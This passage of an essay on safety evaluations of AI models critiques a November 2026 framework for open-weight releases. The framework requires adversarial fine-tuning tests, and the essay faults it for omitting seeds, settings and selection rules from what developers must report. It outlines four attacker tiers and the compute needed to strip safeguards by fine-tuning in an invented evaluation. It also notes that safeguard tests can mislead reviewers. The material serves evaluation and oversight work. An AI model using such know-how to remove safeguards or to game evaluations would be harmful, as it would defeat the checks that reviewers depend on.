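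Reviewers also need more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. An outside reviewer of the invented evaluation could provide a repeatable test with little effort by counting the runs in the logs, confirming that the team had fixed the selection rule before the final scores came in, reading a sample of the demonstrations, and retraining one model with a new seed, which would take 8 GPU-hours. A published statement listing those checks and their results would be much more useful than one saying that the reviewer had full access.

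### What Concordia AI and Z.AI ask developers to disclose

Embedded evaluators are a response to closed models, while the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 is for developers who intend to release their weights. It calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release.

In their framework, Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the ability that a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning, not the ability of the model as released. They therefore recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also say that auditors need full access to the weights and internal states, and that a model more capable than the best closed ones warrants a third-party audit.

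The framework by Tse and colleagues is much less specific about reporting. They recommend releasing detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights. They want model cards to disclose how developers monitor a model's extended reasoning, and they want estimates of the remaining risk to reflect uncertainty about how long safeguards will last. But they don't ask for the data, settings, seeds, selection rule or compute used in the fine-tuning test that they call necessary. This omission is surprising because they cite the study by Qi and colleagues as evidence that tests of safeguards can mislead reviewers, and new seeds were one of the changes that overturned the results in that study.

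The omission matters more because the framework leaves the threshold to developers' holistic judgment. They weigh the model's abilities, the possible attackers and the conditions of use against society's capacity to cope with the harm. Two developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same fine-tuning score, and readers would need the underlying record to see why.

One part of the framework would improve the record directly. It distinguishes four kinds of attacker:

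- ordinary users, who rely on published tools and don't modify the weights
- skilled developers, with public fine-tuning software and a single machine
- professional teams, able to fine-tune the whole model and build software around it
- well-resourced actors, with expertise, private data and compute comparable to a developer's.

A developer could use these categories to fill in the "assumed attacker" field. In the invented evaluation, one machine with eight GPUs could supply the 716 GPU-hours in less than four days, so a skilled developer could afford the computing. But most people in that group couldn't carry out the attack, because it requires 2,000 expert demonstrations, until somebody else published the data or the fine-tuned model.

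If the weights are open, outside researchers can also use the record after release to continue from where the developer stopped. A team with the list of 24 configurations could go straight to settings the developer never tried. Without the list, it might use 576 GPU-hours repeating the same search.
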